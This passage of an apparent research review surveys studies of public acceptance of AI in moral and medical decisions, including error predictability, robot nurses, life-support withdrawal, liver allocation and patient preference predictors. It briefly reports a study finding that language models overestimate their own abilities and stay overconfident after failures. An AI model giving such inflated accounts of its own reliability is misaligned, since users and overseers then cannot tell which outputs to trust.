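| 97% correct, errors anywhere | 30 | 37 (100 scans picked at random) |
| 90% correct, errors only on implant scans | 100 | 10 (the 100 implant scans) |

Nobody knows which scans the more accurate program will misread, so staff can't send those to the radiologist instead. With the less accurate program, they can give the radiologist exactly the scans it would get wrong. This produces fewer errors than the 97% program as long as the radiologist misreads fewer than 30 of the 100 implant scans. If no radiologist is available, or errors are too minor to justify paying one, the more accurate program is better.

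In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) argue that people who know when an AI errs can decide when to accept its advice and when to override it. They found that people learn when an AI errs more easily if it fails consistently and a simple rule, such as "it misreads implants", separates its failures from its successes.

Gans (2026) introduces stakes in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* by comparing an AI to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres, where longer spans are more dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the distance on the long ones, so the average they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If they can tolerate an average of at most 6 metres, they should stay off the bridge unless they can see the spans and avoid the long ones.

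Higher stakes lower the limit a user can tolerate, so it becomes more valuable to know where the weak spans are. Improving the machine also helps, just as doubling the number of supports shrinks the spans to 1 and 4 metres and the experienced average to 3.4, so that even someone who can't see the spans could cross. Enough accuracy can therefore make up for unpredictable failures, unless the stakes are so high that the remaining failures are still intolerable.

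The radiologist and bridge examples show why foreseeable failures should matter, but there is little direct evidence of how much they matter to people. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI error.

A machine could also flag the cases it is likely to get wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that the language models it tested overestimated their ability to solve tasks. All of them remained overconfident after repeated failures, though some became much less so. Models like these would fail to flag many of the cases users most need to know about.

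Otherwise, people have to learn from experience, and they can do that only if they find out which answers were wrong. Biswas and colleagues showed their participants the correct answer after every round. Doctors would rarely get such feedback on a program's orders to switch off ventilators, so they might not learn where the program fails even after thousands of cases. Explanations of the orders might give doctors something to check, whether or not they made the public more willing to approve such decisions.

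## Why moral decisions are kept for humans

Some people would not want a hospital's program to decide whether a patient lives or dies, even if the program never made a mistake. Weizenbaum took that view of several kinds of decision in the 1970s. A recent American survey suggests how common such objections are, at least for whole jobs.

Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations for *Performance or Principle*, a 2025 working paper summarised in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Each person rated a sample of these occupations twice, first considering AI as it is now and then imagining AI that does the job better than humans and costs less. People supported automating 30% of the occupations in the first case and 58% in the second.

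In their paper's abstract, reprinted in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), Friis and Riley distinguish objections based on performance, which fade as the technology improves, from objections of principle, which don't. To measure the second kind, they asked people how far they thought using AI in a job was wrong whatever its benefits. On a scale from 1 to 7, clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86 and search marketers 2.31, according to Search Engine Journal's *Harvard Found The Public Has Little Objection To AI Taking Search Marketers’*.

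Allwork.Space's *Americans Support AI Taking 30% of Jobs, According to New Study* (2026) reports that people had strong moral objections to automating about 12% of occupations, but resisted automating 42% even when the AI was better and cheaper. They therefore resisted automating roughly 30% of occupations without strong moral objections, perhaps because they worried about unemployment or doubted that AI could do the job better.

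High stakes don't explain this list very well, since people's lives rarely depend on a priest. The list also covers jobs rather than decisions. A parent who wants a human childminder may care about affection and company, and might happily let a machine decide when the child naps.

The reasons people give also suggest that principle matters, though their stated reasons may not be their actual ones. *Why (not) use AI?* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025) asked 197 people whether particular AI systems should be developed, and why. Of the 100 asked about AI doing various jobs, 83 approved of an AI that does IT support but only 38 of one that teaches in an elementary school. People who rejected a system were more likely to call it wrong in itself, and some said it would lack empathy.

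### Machines in life-and-death decisions

The best-known experiments on this question are nine studies by the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, published in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018). They chose difficult dilemmas that directly affect human life, in driving, parole, surgery and drone strikes. In most of the studies, about 240 online participants from the United States and Canada read about either a human or a machine making the decision, then rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that decision maker to make such decisions.

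In the surgery story, a car has hit a child called Jason, who will probably be paralysed for life. An operation could repair his spine but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either Dr. Jones or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate.

| Decision | Outcome | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | Not stated | 4.33 | 2.80 |
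| Whether to grant parole | Not stated | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Operating on Jason | He dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Operating on Jason | He recovers fully | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Firing a missile at a suspected terrorist | Misses him and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Firing a missile at a suspected terrorist | Average of a failed and a successful strike | 3.53 | 1.90 |

People rated the machine lower in every case, even when the operation was a complete success, so they weren't objecting only to bad results. But they were rating whether the machine should make such decisions at all, and they could have seen one success as luck rather than evidence that the machine was good at them.

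Two further experiments therefore gave participants success rates. In one, 201 people chose whether Dr. Jones or HealthComp should decide about the operation. Only 7% chose the machine when both had a success rate of 75%, but 72% chose it when its rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%.

Most of these people responded to evidence of competence, as Moor thought they should. The other 28% chose a doctor whose decisions turn out badly five times as often. Some may share Weizenbaum's view, and others may have doubted the figures.

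In the other experiment, each person rated only one decision maker, after reading that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. HealthComp's average rating was 2.49 and Dr. Jones's was 2.94, and ratings did not differ significantly between success rates of 75% and 95%. People even rated a machine with a 95% success rate slightly below a doctor with a 75% rate (2.63 against 2.94), although chance could explain that gap (p = 0.067).

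Bigman and Gray take this as evidence that the aversion is hard to overcome. But the higher success rate didn't significantly improve people's views of the doctor either, so people may have paid little attention to the figure when they had nothing to compare it with. If so, telling the public that a program is 95% accurate may achieve little unless people also see the doctors' record.

In another study, 100 people could choose a machine called HealthComp, Dr. Jones, or Dr. Jones with advice from HealthComp. Sixty-four chose the doctor with advice, 32 the doctor alone and 4 the machine. Most people were willing to let a machine advise the doctor, but few wanted to leave the decision to one whose record they didn't know.

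All the decisions in the nine studies had moral weight. Bigman and Gray acknowledge that people might dislike machines making non-moral decisions just as much. The studies therefore show that people object to machines making these decisions, but they don't establish that moral weight is the reason.

### No mind, no sense of the individual, or nobody to blame

According to Bigman and Gray, people keep moral decisions for humans because they think machines lack a complete mind. Their account distinguishes agency, the capacity to think and plan, from experience, the capacity to feel. In the parole study, people rated the computer's agency at 2.73 out of 5 and a human committee's at 3.88. The gap in experience was much wider, with the computer rated at 1.20 and the committee at 3.70.

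These ratings statistically accounted for part of the gap in acceptability between humans and machines in some studies and nearly all of it in others. That doesn't prove that people object because they think machines lack minds, since people who already dislike the idea of a machine deciding on parole may also be less willing to believe it can think.

An additional experiment provides better evidence by varying how much of a mind the decision maker seems to have. All the participants read about a human officer who orders a risky drone strike. They found his decision more acceptable when he was described as having a high capacity for thought rather than a low one (3.27 against 2.71), and likewise for feeling (3.24 against 2.76).

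Presenting the machine as having feelings was less successful. Some participants heard HealthComp say in an expressive voice that it had emotions, while others heard it say in a flat voice that it had none. Acceptability was 2.43 in the first group and 2.29 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But even those who heard the expressive voice rated its capacity to feel at only 1.95 out of 5, so the experiment couldn't show how they would treat a machine they believed had feelings. Bigman and Gray suspect that some people also found the emotional machine unsettling.

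A second explanation is uniqueness neglect, the belief that a machine will overlook what is special about a person's case. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) cites work on medical AI by Longoni and colleagues (2019) for this worry. This worry fits Utz and colleagues' finding that people were less open to an algorithm in the ventilator decision when they imagined being the patient rather than the physician.

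Uniqueness neglect, the concern that a machine will overlook what is distinctive about a person, is partly a worry about mistakes. A program might miss an unusual allergy, for example, and choose the wrong drug. If machines were perfect, the concern would remain only if people wanted individual attention for its own sake. A prisoner might want a parole board to listen to his account of how he has changed, even if listening didn't improve its predictions. Uniqueness neglect explains less about the drone strikes, because nobody expects the officer to get to know the target.

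A third explanation is that nobody can be held responsible for a machine's decision. *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 30 residents of Finnish care homes, whose average age was 80. They heard a story in which a robot nurse, on a doctor's orders, forces medicine on a patient who has refused it.

Two thirds of the residents held the supervising doctor or the robot's programmer responsible. Many were unsure who should ultimately be held responsible, but they were adamant that the robot could not be. Many also missed having somebody to talk to, because a human nurse could explain the order or go back and question the doctor. A 91-year-old woman said of the robot, "I don't know if the doctor has actually ordered it".

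Like Renier and colleagues' experiment on John's rejected application, the interviews don't show how much accountability matters compared with other concerns.

### Predicting which uses of AI people accept

A larger study does allow some comparison. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, covered 100 uses, from thanking an AI assistant to letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The 589 US participants each judged 12 of them. For each use, they ticked any of five qualities that applied:

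- it is risky
- it creates benefit to someone
- it is dishonest
- it is unnatural
- it reduces accountability

They then rated how acceptable the use was, from 1 to 7. Thanking an assistant scored highest, at 6.01, and nuclear weapons lowest, at 1.31.

For each use, the researchers fitted a formula to the other 99 and used it to predict that use's average acceptability from the share of people who ticked each quality. The predictions explained 91.4% of the variance in average acceptability between uses. Risk and benefit alone explained 69.6%, so people's objections evidently go beyond the harm a machine might do.

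For uses by organisations, the fitted formula is:

acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risk + 1.05 × benefit − 2.27 × dishonesty − 2.62 × unnaturalness − 0.99 × reduced accountability

Each quality is measured as the share of people who saw it in that use of AI, from 0 to 1. For example, of the people who judged AI that decides criminal sentences without human review, 91% called it risky, 20% beneficial, 39% dishonest and 50% unnatural, and 62% said it reduced accountability. The formula gives 1.83 for this use, and the actual average was 1.85.

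If nobody had thought AI sentencing was risky, the formula would give 3.3, still below the neutral midpoint of 4. If nobody had thought it reduced accountability, but all other answers had stayed the same, the formula would give only 2.4. However, the formula describes differences between uses, so it can't show what would happen if people changed their minds about one use.

Reduced accountability had a measurable effect on the acceptability of organisational uses but not of personal ones. That makes sense if people want to hold a court or an employer to account but care less about accountability when somebody lets an AI plan their dinner. Even for organisations, unnaturalness had a larger coefficient than reduced accountability. That result is hard to interpret, because someone might call a robot judge unnatural for having no feelings, for being unfamiliar, or just because they dislike the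 idea. The final list didn't include lacking a mind or ignoring what is unique about a person, so the study can't rank those explanations against reduced accountability.

The 91.4% should also be treated with caution because averaging removes most of the disagreement between individuals. Only 36.7% of the variance in individual ratings came from differences between uses. People who dislike a use may also tick every bad quality. To reduce this problem, Eriksson and colleagues scored each quality separately among people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, then averaged the two scores. The five qualities still explained 46.6% of the variance, a lower figure that is harder to explain as people expressing the same opinion twice.

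### The robot nurse and the patient who refuses

All three explanations give reasons why people might object to a machine deciding, but they don't explain why people would object to one decision and accept the opposite one. People did this in four experiments that Laakasuo and colleagues based on the care home story, with about 1,900 participants in total.

In the story, set in 2035, a doctor orders a nurse to make sure a patient takes a medicine, but the patient refuses. The medicine would help, but the nurse has information suggesting it isn't absolutely necessary. The nurse is either a human or an advanced robot, and either forces the medicine on the patient or respects the refusal. People judged the nurse's action on a seven-point scale made up of ten questions, such as whether it was morally right or inhumane.

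In the first experiment, 135 visitors to a Finnish library judged a robot nurse almost one point more harshly than a human nurse for forcing medicine on a patient. When the nurse respected the patient's refusal, their judgments of the robot and the human did not differ significantly.

This is an example of moral judgment asymmetry, which means judging the same decision differently when a machine makes it than when a human does. The asymmetry can also favour the machine. Laakasuo and colleagues (2025) describe a military experiment by Malle and colleagues (2019) in which people blamed an AI less than a human pilot for disobeying an order to launch a missile. Laakasuo and colleagues also found an asymmetry in some end-of-life decisions.

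The later nurse experiments tested several explanations for the result:

| What the researchers varied | Did people still judge the robot more harshly for forcing the medicine? |
|---|---|
| Whether colleagues thought the nurse competent or error-prone | Yes, in both cases |
| Whether the patient died of a sudden illness the next day | Yes, whether the patient lived or died |
| Whether a human or an AI doctor gave the order | Yes, with no significant difference between the two |

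People were probably not worried only about the robot's competence. In the competence experiment, run online with 981 people, the gap between robot and human was still about 0.6 points when colleagues praised the nurse's work, compared with about 0.7 when they doubted it.

The last experiment does not fit the responsibility explanation well. With an AI doctor and a robot nurse, no human gives the order or carries it out, so it should be harder to say who is responsible. If this difficulty were people's main objection, they should have judged the robot even more harshly than they did when a human doctor gave the order, but they didn't. They may have assumed that the hospital was responsible either way.

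A general dislike of machine minds doesn't predict the pattern either. The robot has the same mind, or lack of one, whether it forces the medicine on the patient or leaves it on the tray. If people disapproved of its decisions because it can't think or feel, they should have disapproved of both. Laakasuo and colleagues make this argument in their 2025 paper. Some care home residents even thought forced medication would be worse from a human nurse, because the nurse would know what they were doing.

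Bigman and Gray's results can still be right, because they asked who should be allowed to decide, while participants in the nurse experiments judged whether a particular decision was good. Someone may think that a child should never have to choose between two parents but still approve of the child's choice. Similarly, people may not want robots to make medical decisions but still approve when a robot makes the right one.

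A mind may also matter more for some decisions than for others. Perhaps only someone who can feel fear should be allowed to overrule a frightened patient, while respecting a refusal doesn't require that ability. This would fit the results, but the theory would have to specify in advance which decisions require a mind. Uniqueness neglect fits a little more easily, because a robot that respects a refusal is at least responding to what this particular patient wants.

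The experiments don't show what people liked about the robot that left the patient alone. It respected the patient's wishes, disobeyed a doctor and avoided using force, and any of these could have made its decision acceptable. In this version of the story, the robot also let a human decide, because it accepted the patient's refusal.

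## Withdrawing life support

Unlike the patient in the robot nurse story, who could refuse the medicine, a patient in a coma cannot refuse treatment or ask for it, so somebody else has to decide whether the ventilator stays on. According to *I Wish I Knew*, a study of how well older couples know each other's wishes, most deaths in intensive care follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life support, and very few of these patients can take part in that decision.

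Most people accept that doctors sometimes stop treatment. Rydvall and Lynöe (2008), in *Withholding and withdrawing life-sustaining treatment*, presented 501 members of the Swedish public and 289 doctors with the case of a 72-year-old woman who had suffered a severe brain haemorrhage. Ten days after surgery she was still deeply unconscious and could no longer breathe without a ventilator. 77.7% of the public and 94.1% of the doctors chose an argument for stopping the ventilator as the one that mattered most to them. Only about half of the public sample replied, so people interested in the subject may be overrepresented.

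No machine took part in that decision. In their 2025 paper, Laakasuo and colleagues report eight experiments, with 5,837 people in total, on what changes when one does.

| Experiment | People in the main analysis | What varied |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | 628 English speakers | Human or robot doctor; life support switched off or kept on |
| 1b | 301 Czech speakers | The same |
| 2a | 285 Finnish speakers | All-human, mixed or all-machine team; life support always switched off |
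| 2b | 401 English speakers | The same |
| 3 | 1,154 English speakers | Human or machine adviser; human or machine decider; both outcomes |
| 4 | 830 online participants | Human or robot doctor; four ways of letting a conscious patient die |
| 5 | 1,089 online participants | Human or robot doctor; competent or error-prone; both outcomes |
| 6 | 1,097 online participants | Robot doctor only; how explainable and how accurate it is |

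### A man five years in a coma

The story takes place in 2051, when machine learning allows doctors to predict medical outcomes accurately. Andy has been in a coma for five years since a traffic accident, and a ventilator keeps him alive. In experiments 1a and 1b, a single doctor, either human or robot, reviews Andy's data and concludes that he will most likely never regain consciousness. The doctor then switches the ventilator off or keeps it on. Each participant read one version and rated the decision on a seven-point scale using six statements, such as that the doctor "did what was right".

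People approved less of switching off life support when the doctor was a robot than when the doctor was human. The difference was 0.76 points in the English-speaking sample and 0.52 in the Czech one. When the doctor kept life support on, neither sample rated the human and the robot significantly differently.

In the English-speaking sample, people rated switching off Andy's life support 0.48 points higher than keeping it on, averaged over the human and robot doctors. The researchers hadn't expected this preference. The two doctors' ratings differed only when they switched it off, so the preference works out at almost 0.9 points for the human and about 0.1 for the robot.

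### Machines as advisers and as deciders

In experiments 2 and 3, one doctor or AI recommends switching off the ventilator but has no authority to do so. A second doctor reviews the recommendation and decides. Experiments 2a and 2b compared an all-human team, an AI that advises a human doctor, and an AI that advises a robot doctor. Approval fell as machines did more of the work. The all-human team scored higher than the other two teams taken together, by 0.57 points in the Finnish sample and 0.77 in the English-speaking one.

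Experiment 3 added a human who advises a robot, and every participant judged both possible outcomes. As before, approval of switching off life support fell steadily from the all-human team to the all-machine team, but approval of keeping it on was the same for every team.

Having a human make the final decision therefore didn't fully restore approval when an AI had recommended ending treatment. In Bigman and Gray's surgery study, by contrast, most people wanted the doctor to have a machine's advice. One reason may be that the human decider in Andy's story is a junior physician and the AI takes the place of a senior one, so participants doubted that the junior would overrule it.

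### A patient who asks to die

The patient in experiment 4 is conscious, elderly and terminally ill. He feels that he is suffocating, and he repeatedly tells his doctor that he doesn't want to suffer any more. The doctor, a human called Roger or a robot called Roger-X, does one of four things:

- never puts him on a respirator
- removes the respirator
- gives him drugs for the pain, which kill him as a side effect
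- gives him drugs in order to end his life

Overall, people approved of the human doctor more than the robot, by 0.43 points. The paper reports no statistically significant gap for removing the respirator (0.29 points, p = 0.15), but people approved significantly less of the robot for each of the other three acts, including giving drugs meant to end the patient's life.

In the abstract, however, the gap disappears for active euthanasia in general, with lethal injection as one example. A University of Turku press release, *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less* (2025), repeats this version. The paper's general discussion gives another account, in which the asymmetry appears only for medically assisted death.

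Some of this confusion may come from the word "asymmetry". It can mean that people approve less of a robot than of a human for the same act, or that approval of the robot drops from one act to another while approval of the human doesn't. Assisted death does stand out in the second sense, because the robot scored significantly lower for it than for the other three acts and the human didn't. The gap didn't vanish for lethal drugs in either sense.

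Even the result for removing the respirator is weak evidence that a patient's request makes a difference. The plausible range for that gap, −0.11 to 0.70 points, includes the average gap of 0.43. In the analysis the researchers had planned, the gap didn't vary significantly between the four acts. They then dropped one of the six statements from their scale because the pattern of answers to it was odd. People may have objected to the robot about equally in all four cases.

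### Competence, accuracy and explanations

Experiment 5 used the case of the comatose patient again and included a description of the doctor's record. Colleagues either praised the doctor's precision or complained of constant mistakes. When the human and robot doctors were both competent, people approved of the robot switching off life support about as much as they approved of the human doing so (a gap of 0.15 points, p = 0.19).

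But a gap now appeared in approval of keeping the patient alive, which was 0.47 points lower when a competent robot made that decision than when a competent human did. Perhaps people see a human who leaves the ventilator on despite predicting no recovery as compassionate, but think a precise machine that does the same is ignoring its own forecast. The experiment didn't test this explanation. It does show that a good reputation can shift people's objection from withdrawing life support to continuing it, without removing the objection.

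In experiment 6, all participants read about a competent robot that switches off life support. For half of them, the robot used a method it could easily explain, such as a decision tree, and for the rest it used one it couldn't, such as a deep neural network. The robot also stated the accuracy of its past predictions, which was between 77% and 97%, and said that a single senior doctor does much worse.

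People approved of the explainable robot only 0.21 points more than the unexplainable one, and explainability accounted for less than 1% of the variance in their ratings. An unexplainable robot got the same approval if it was about 12 percentage points more accurate. Accuracy didn't matter much either, since raising it from 77% to 97% increased approval by only about 0.4 points. The experiment didn't include a human doctor for comparison, so it can't show whether people would approve of an accurate or explainable robot as much as a human.

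The effects in the other experiments are also small. The combination of who decided and what they decided explained about 2% of the variance in experiments 1a and 1b, and half a percent or less in experiment 3. Most participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The Czech participants were unpaid volunteers, some of whom the team recruited at science fiction conventions. Laakasuo and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance, but they describe the work as exploratory because none of those hypotheses held consistently. The lower approval of a robot that switches off life support is still fairly convincing, because it appeared in three languages.

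### What people may be objecting to

Andy's life is at stake whichever way the doctor decides, so high stakes can't explain why the robot lost approval for only one of the decisions. Switching the ventilator off is final, while a doctor who keeps it on can change course later. This difference can explain the gap only if people also believe something different about the machine, because switching it off is just as final when a human does it, and people approved of a human doing that more than of a human keeping it on.

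They may doubt its prognosis. Laakasuo and colleagues, who credit an anonymous reviewer with the idea, suggest that people want a doctor to play it safe when the prognosis is uncertain. If *q* is the chance that Andy would wake up, switching off does less expected harm than keeping the ventilator on when:

*q* × harm of ending a life that would have recovered < (1 − *q*) × harm of prolonging a life that would not

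Suppose the harm on the left is 99 times as great as the harm on the right. Switching off life support is then the better choice only if *q* is below 1%. If someone thinks Andy has a 0.5% chance of waking when a doctor has judged that he won't, and a 2% chance when a robot has, they should approve of the doctor switching it off but not of the robot doing so. Doubts too small to matter in most decisions would be enough to reverse this one.

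The result for competent doctors in experiment 5 fits this account, but the account also implies that a less trusted robot should get more approval than a human for keeping Andy alive. The researchers did not find this in any single experiment, but they found a small difference in this direction when they pooled the seven experiments that included human doctors. Approval for keeping life support on was 0.08 standard deviations above average when AI was involved and 0.06 below when only humans were. Approval for switching it off was 0.08 below average when AI was involved and 0.24 above when only humans were.

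People may also object to a machine acting without knowing what Andy wanted. Laakasuo and colleagues suspect that people see withdrawing life support from an unconscious patient as a violation of his autonomy, which they tolerate less from a robot. But keeping him alive may also violate his wishes. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) cites a survey of 1,311 American adults in which 75% would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The autonomy explanation works only if people think that ending treatment requires the patient's consent and continuing it doesn't.

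Experiment 4 can't isolate the effect of the patient's stated wishes, because he also differed from Andy in age, illness, consciousness and suffering. A better test would leave Andy in his coma and vary only whether he had left written instructions. Laakasuo and colleagues propose adding such instructions, and the family's consent, to future stories. For now, doubt about the machine's competence has more support than the other explanations, but it doesn't explain the gap that appeared when a competent robot kept the patient alive.

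### Letting AI allocate livers

*Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* (Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 172 people in the UK about another irreversible decision, letting AI help decide who gets a donor liver. Patients with end-stage liver failure have no other treatment, so those who don't get a transplant in time die. Even so, 69.2% of respondents found the use of AI acceptable, compared with 84.3% for AI in medicine generally.

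This doesn't contradict the experiments on life support, because the question was different. The researchers left out any comparison with a human because they expected it to count against the AI. People may find AI acceptable and still prefer a doctor. Most respondents (87.2%) also agreed that a transplant committee should be able to overrule the AI.

The respondents' reasons suggest why people might view AI differently when it allocates livers than when it decides whether to withdraw a ventilator. Most expected AI to be more consistent (89%) and less biased (82%) than humans. Consistency and impartiality matter a lot when many patients compete for one organ, but in Andy's story nobody else is waiting for the ventilator. But 73.3% thought AI was less likely to consider the nuances of a case, and 61.6% thought it would dehumanise healthcare. Of the concerns the researchers measured, dehumanisation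 best predicted how unacceptable people found the AI.

Hospitals have also used formulas to rank patients for liver transplants since the early 2000s. The UK's current formula uses 21 characteristics of the patient and 7 of the donor to predict how much a transplant would extend the patient's life. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues point out that urgency and survival are easier to quantify than an intensive care patient's future quality of life.

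Public acceptance matters here because transplants depend on donors. In the survey, 10.5% of respondents agreed that they would be less likely to donate their organs if AI were used, while 72.7% disagreed. If those who agreed acted on this, patients could die for lack of a liver, even if the AI allocated the available livers well.

### A model of what doctors would do

In *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, the Dutch team of Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026) tried to quantify how doctors make decisions about life support. They gave 36 intensive care doctors 25 invented cases each. For every case, the doctors chose to continue life support, continue it for a one-week trial, or withdraw it. The researchers then calculated how much weight the doctors gave to each of twelve criteria, including age, frailty, expected disabilities and the values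 of the patient or family.

The resulting tool gives each option a score and turns the scores into the share of doctors who would choose it:

share choosing an option = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all three options

Withdrawing always scores 0. Continuing and the trial each start from a fixed number, which each criterion raises or lowers. One example is a slightly frail 70-year-old who had one to five years to live before this illness, isn't improving but suffers little, and faces a couple more months in intensive care. She will probably be left with mild heart problems, moderate lung problems and some neurological disability. If she might accept those disabilities, the published weights give continuing a score of 1.30 and the trial 0.96. The predicted share for continuing is its exponentiated score divided by the sum of all three, or 3.67 ÷ (3.67 + 2.62 + 1), which is about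 50%.

| How the patient or family would probably see the physical disabilities | Continue | One-week trial | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibly acceptable | 50% | 36% | 14% |
| Most likely unacceptable | 9% | 25% | 66% |

Changing that one answer raises the predicted share of doctors who would withdraw treatment from about one in seven to two in three. Each extra 15 years of age divides the odds of continuing treatment rather than withdrawing it by about six.

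Because the weights are visible, this tool avoids the problem Weizenbaum saw in large programs whose rules nobody knows. Doctors still can't use it to check whether the weights are right, because if most of the 36 doctors give too much weight to age, so does the model. Thoral and colleagues warn that it could reinforce majority opinion, which is partly why it shows how many doctors would choose each option instead of recommending one. The invented cases also had no diagnosis and showed each patient at a single moment, whereas in practice doctors reassess patients over days or weeks.

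Doctors' choices also cannot stand in for patients' choices. Rydvall and Lynöe found doctors more willing than the public to stop the ventilator, but Thoral and colleagues cite choice experiments in which the public chose to withdraw treatment more often than doctors and nurses did. Thoral and colleagues recommend testing their model with the public and patient associations.

### How well relatives know what a patient wants

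The Dutch model gives great weight to the patient's values, but somebody has to find out what they are. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* says that most people never write an advance directive, a document that sets out the treatments they would want. Doctors therefore turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative. The surrogate either tries to choose what the patient would have chosen (the standard of substituted judgment) or chooses what would be best for the patient (the best-interests standard).

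Surrogates often guess wrong about what patients would want. Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies in which 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates considered imaginary medical crises. The patients said what they would want, and the surrogates, who hadn't heard their answers, predicted them correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin appointed by law, and talking about the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help. In several studies, doctors were less accurate than surrogates.

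*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reviewed studies that included scenarios of dementia or other cognitive impairment and found that predictions had a median accuracy of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%. One of those studies linked earlier conversations to more accurate predictions.

Even a high score may say little about how well surrogates know the patient. For *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients and their surrogates considered treatment for a stroke. In one scenario their answers matched 96% of the time, but 97.5% of patients wanted the drug on offer and 97.5% of surrogates predicted that they would. With so many people giving the same answer, about 95.1% of pairs would match by chance. A common measure called kappa corrects for this:

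kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.96 − 0.951) ÷ (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims that surrogates are no more reliable than chance. That is too sweeping if chance means a coin toss, since 68% is well above half. But a surrogate who knew nothing about the patient could also beat a coin toss by always giving the most popular answer.

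Shalowitz and colleagues tested almost exactly that, using a simple rule based on surveys of the American public. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and don't want it otherwise. It was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates in 78.4% of the same cases. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier than those the researchers had to leave out.

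On average, the rule predicts patients' wishes as accurately as relatives do, but it is always wrong about patients who would want to stay alive in a permanent coma. A daughter might know that her father holds this unusual view.

### Programs that predict a patient's wishes

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes a more refined version, which Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014. Their Patient Preference Predictor would use large surveys to relate treatment preferences to traits such as age, religion and education, then predict what a particular patient would want. Critics object that this threatens the patient's autonomy. In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, the objection is that a decision should reflect the patient's own values, not what people of the same age or race tend to want.

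A personalised predictor would answer part of this objection. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend training a language model on material by or about the patient. They haven't finished testing their own prototype, but they cite a similar one that another team built with different methods, which was up to 70.6% accurate. That is slightly above the 68% for surrogates, though the two figures come from different tests.

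Nobody can check such a prediction against the wishes of a patient who dies. Earp and colleagues accept this and note that relatives' predictions can't be checked either. They propose comparing all the methods on people who can still speak for themselves. But what people want now may differ from what they would want later. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences in ways that were hard to predict.

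Medical records are a risky source for these programs. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the orders in patients' records matched their stated end-of-life wishes only 30.2% of the time. A program that learns from such orders may learn what hospitals do rather than what patients want. Its mistakes could also affect some groups more than others. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, and *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) attributes this to cultural differences and historical mistrust. A program couldn't tell from the records alone whether a patient wants every treatment or fears that doctors will give up too soon.

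### Training an AI to speak for you

Another approach is to let people correct the program while they still can. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that 15 people in Singapore tried out as their future proxy. All were at least 40, and most had personal or family experience of serious illness. They told the agent what they valued and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. In each of five scenarios, they decided whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped, then saw the agent's recommendation and the reasons for it.

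Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%), but its recommendation had matched the choice they made beforehand in only 56 (74.7%). In the other nine cases where they agreed, the agent recommended the opposite of their first choice and they changed their minds. Its reasoning may have helped them work out what they wanted, or it may have just persuaded them. An unconscious patient could not reconsider, so only the 56 matches would count in the agent's favour.

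Participants had different ideas about what the agent should do. Some wanted help thinking through their wishes or starting a conversation with elderly parents. Others imagined an advocate that would defend their wishes against relatives who weren't ready to let them die. One woman said she would trust the agent over a doctor, who she believed would be legally required to attempt resuscitation. Another participant trusted the agent because she had trained it, but still wanted a human witness, and said, "It's just so cold when it's just me and the bot."

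These people had chosen and instructed their own proxy, whereas Andy had no say in who decided for him. Having that control may make a machine's role easier to accept, but a study of 15 volunteers with no human proxy for comparison can't show that it does.

Relatives may not want to give up their role, even to a program that predicts the patient's wishes better than they do. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had already made medical decisions for someone else. Twenty-one supported using a predictor, but a common view was that surrogates should determine how the decision is made, even if the patient's preferences differ. The other five wouldn't use a predictor, however accurate, because they had based their decisions on what they thought was best for the patient rather than on what the patient would have chosen.

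## Human review and the final say

People rarely face a simple yes-or-no choice about using a machine. The Pew Research Center found that Americans are open to AI in many healthcare jobs but largely don't want it to work without human oversight. Human review means that a person checks a machine's output before it takes effect. The final say is the authority to settle a decision after all the advice is in. A person may have one role without the other, as when a nurse checks a program's orders but can't overrule them, or a hospital director has that authority but never looks at an order.

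### Levels of automation

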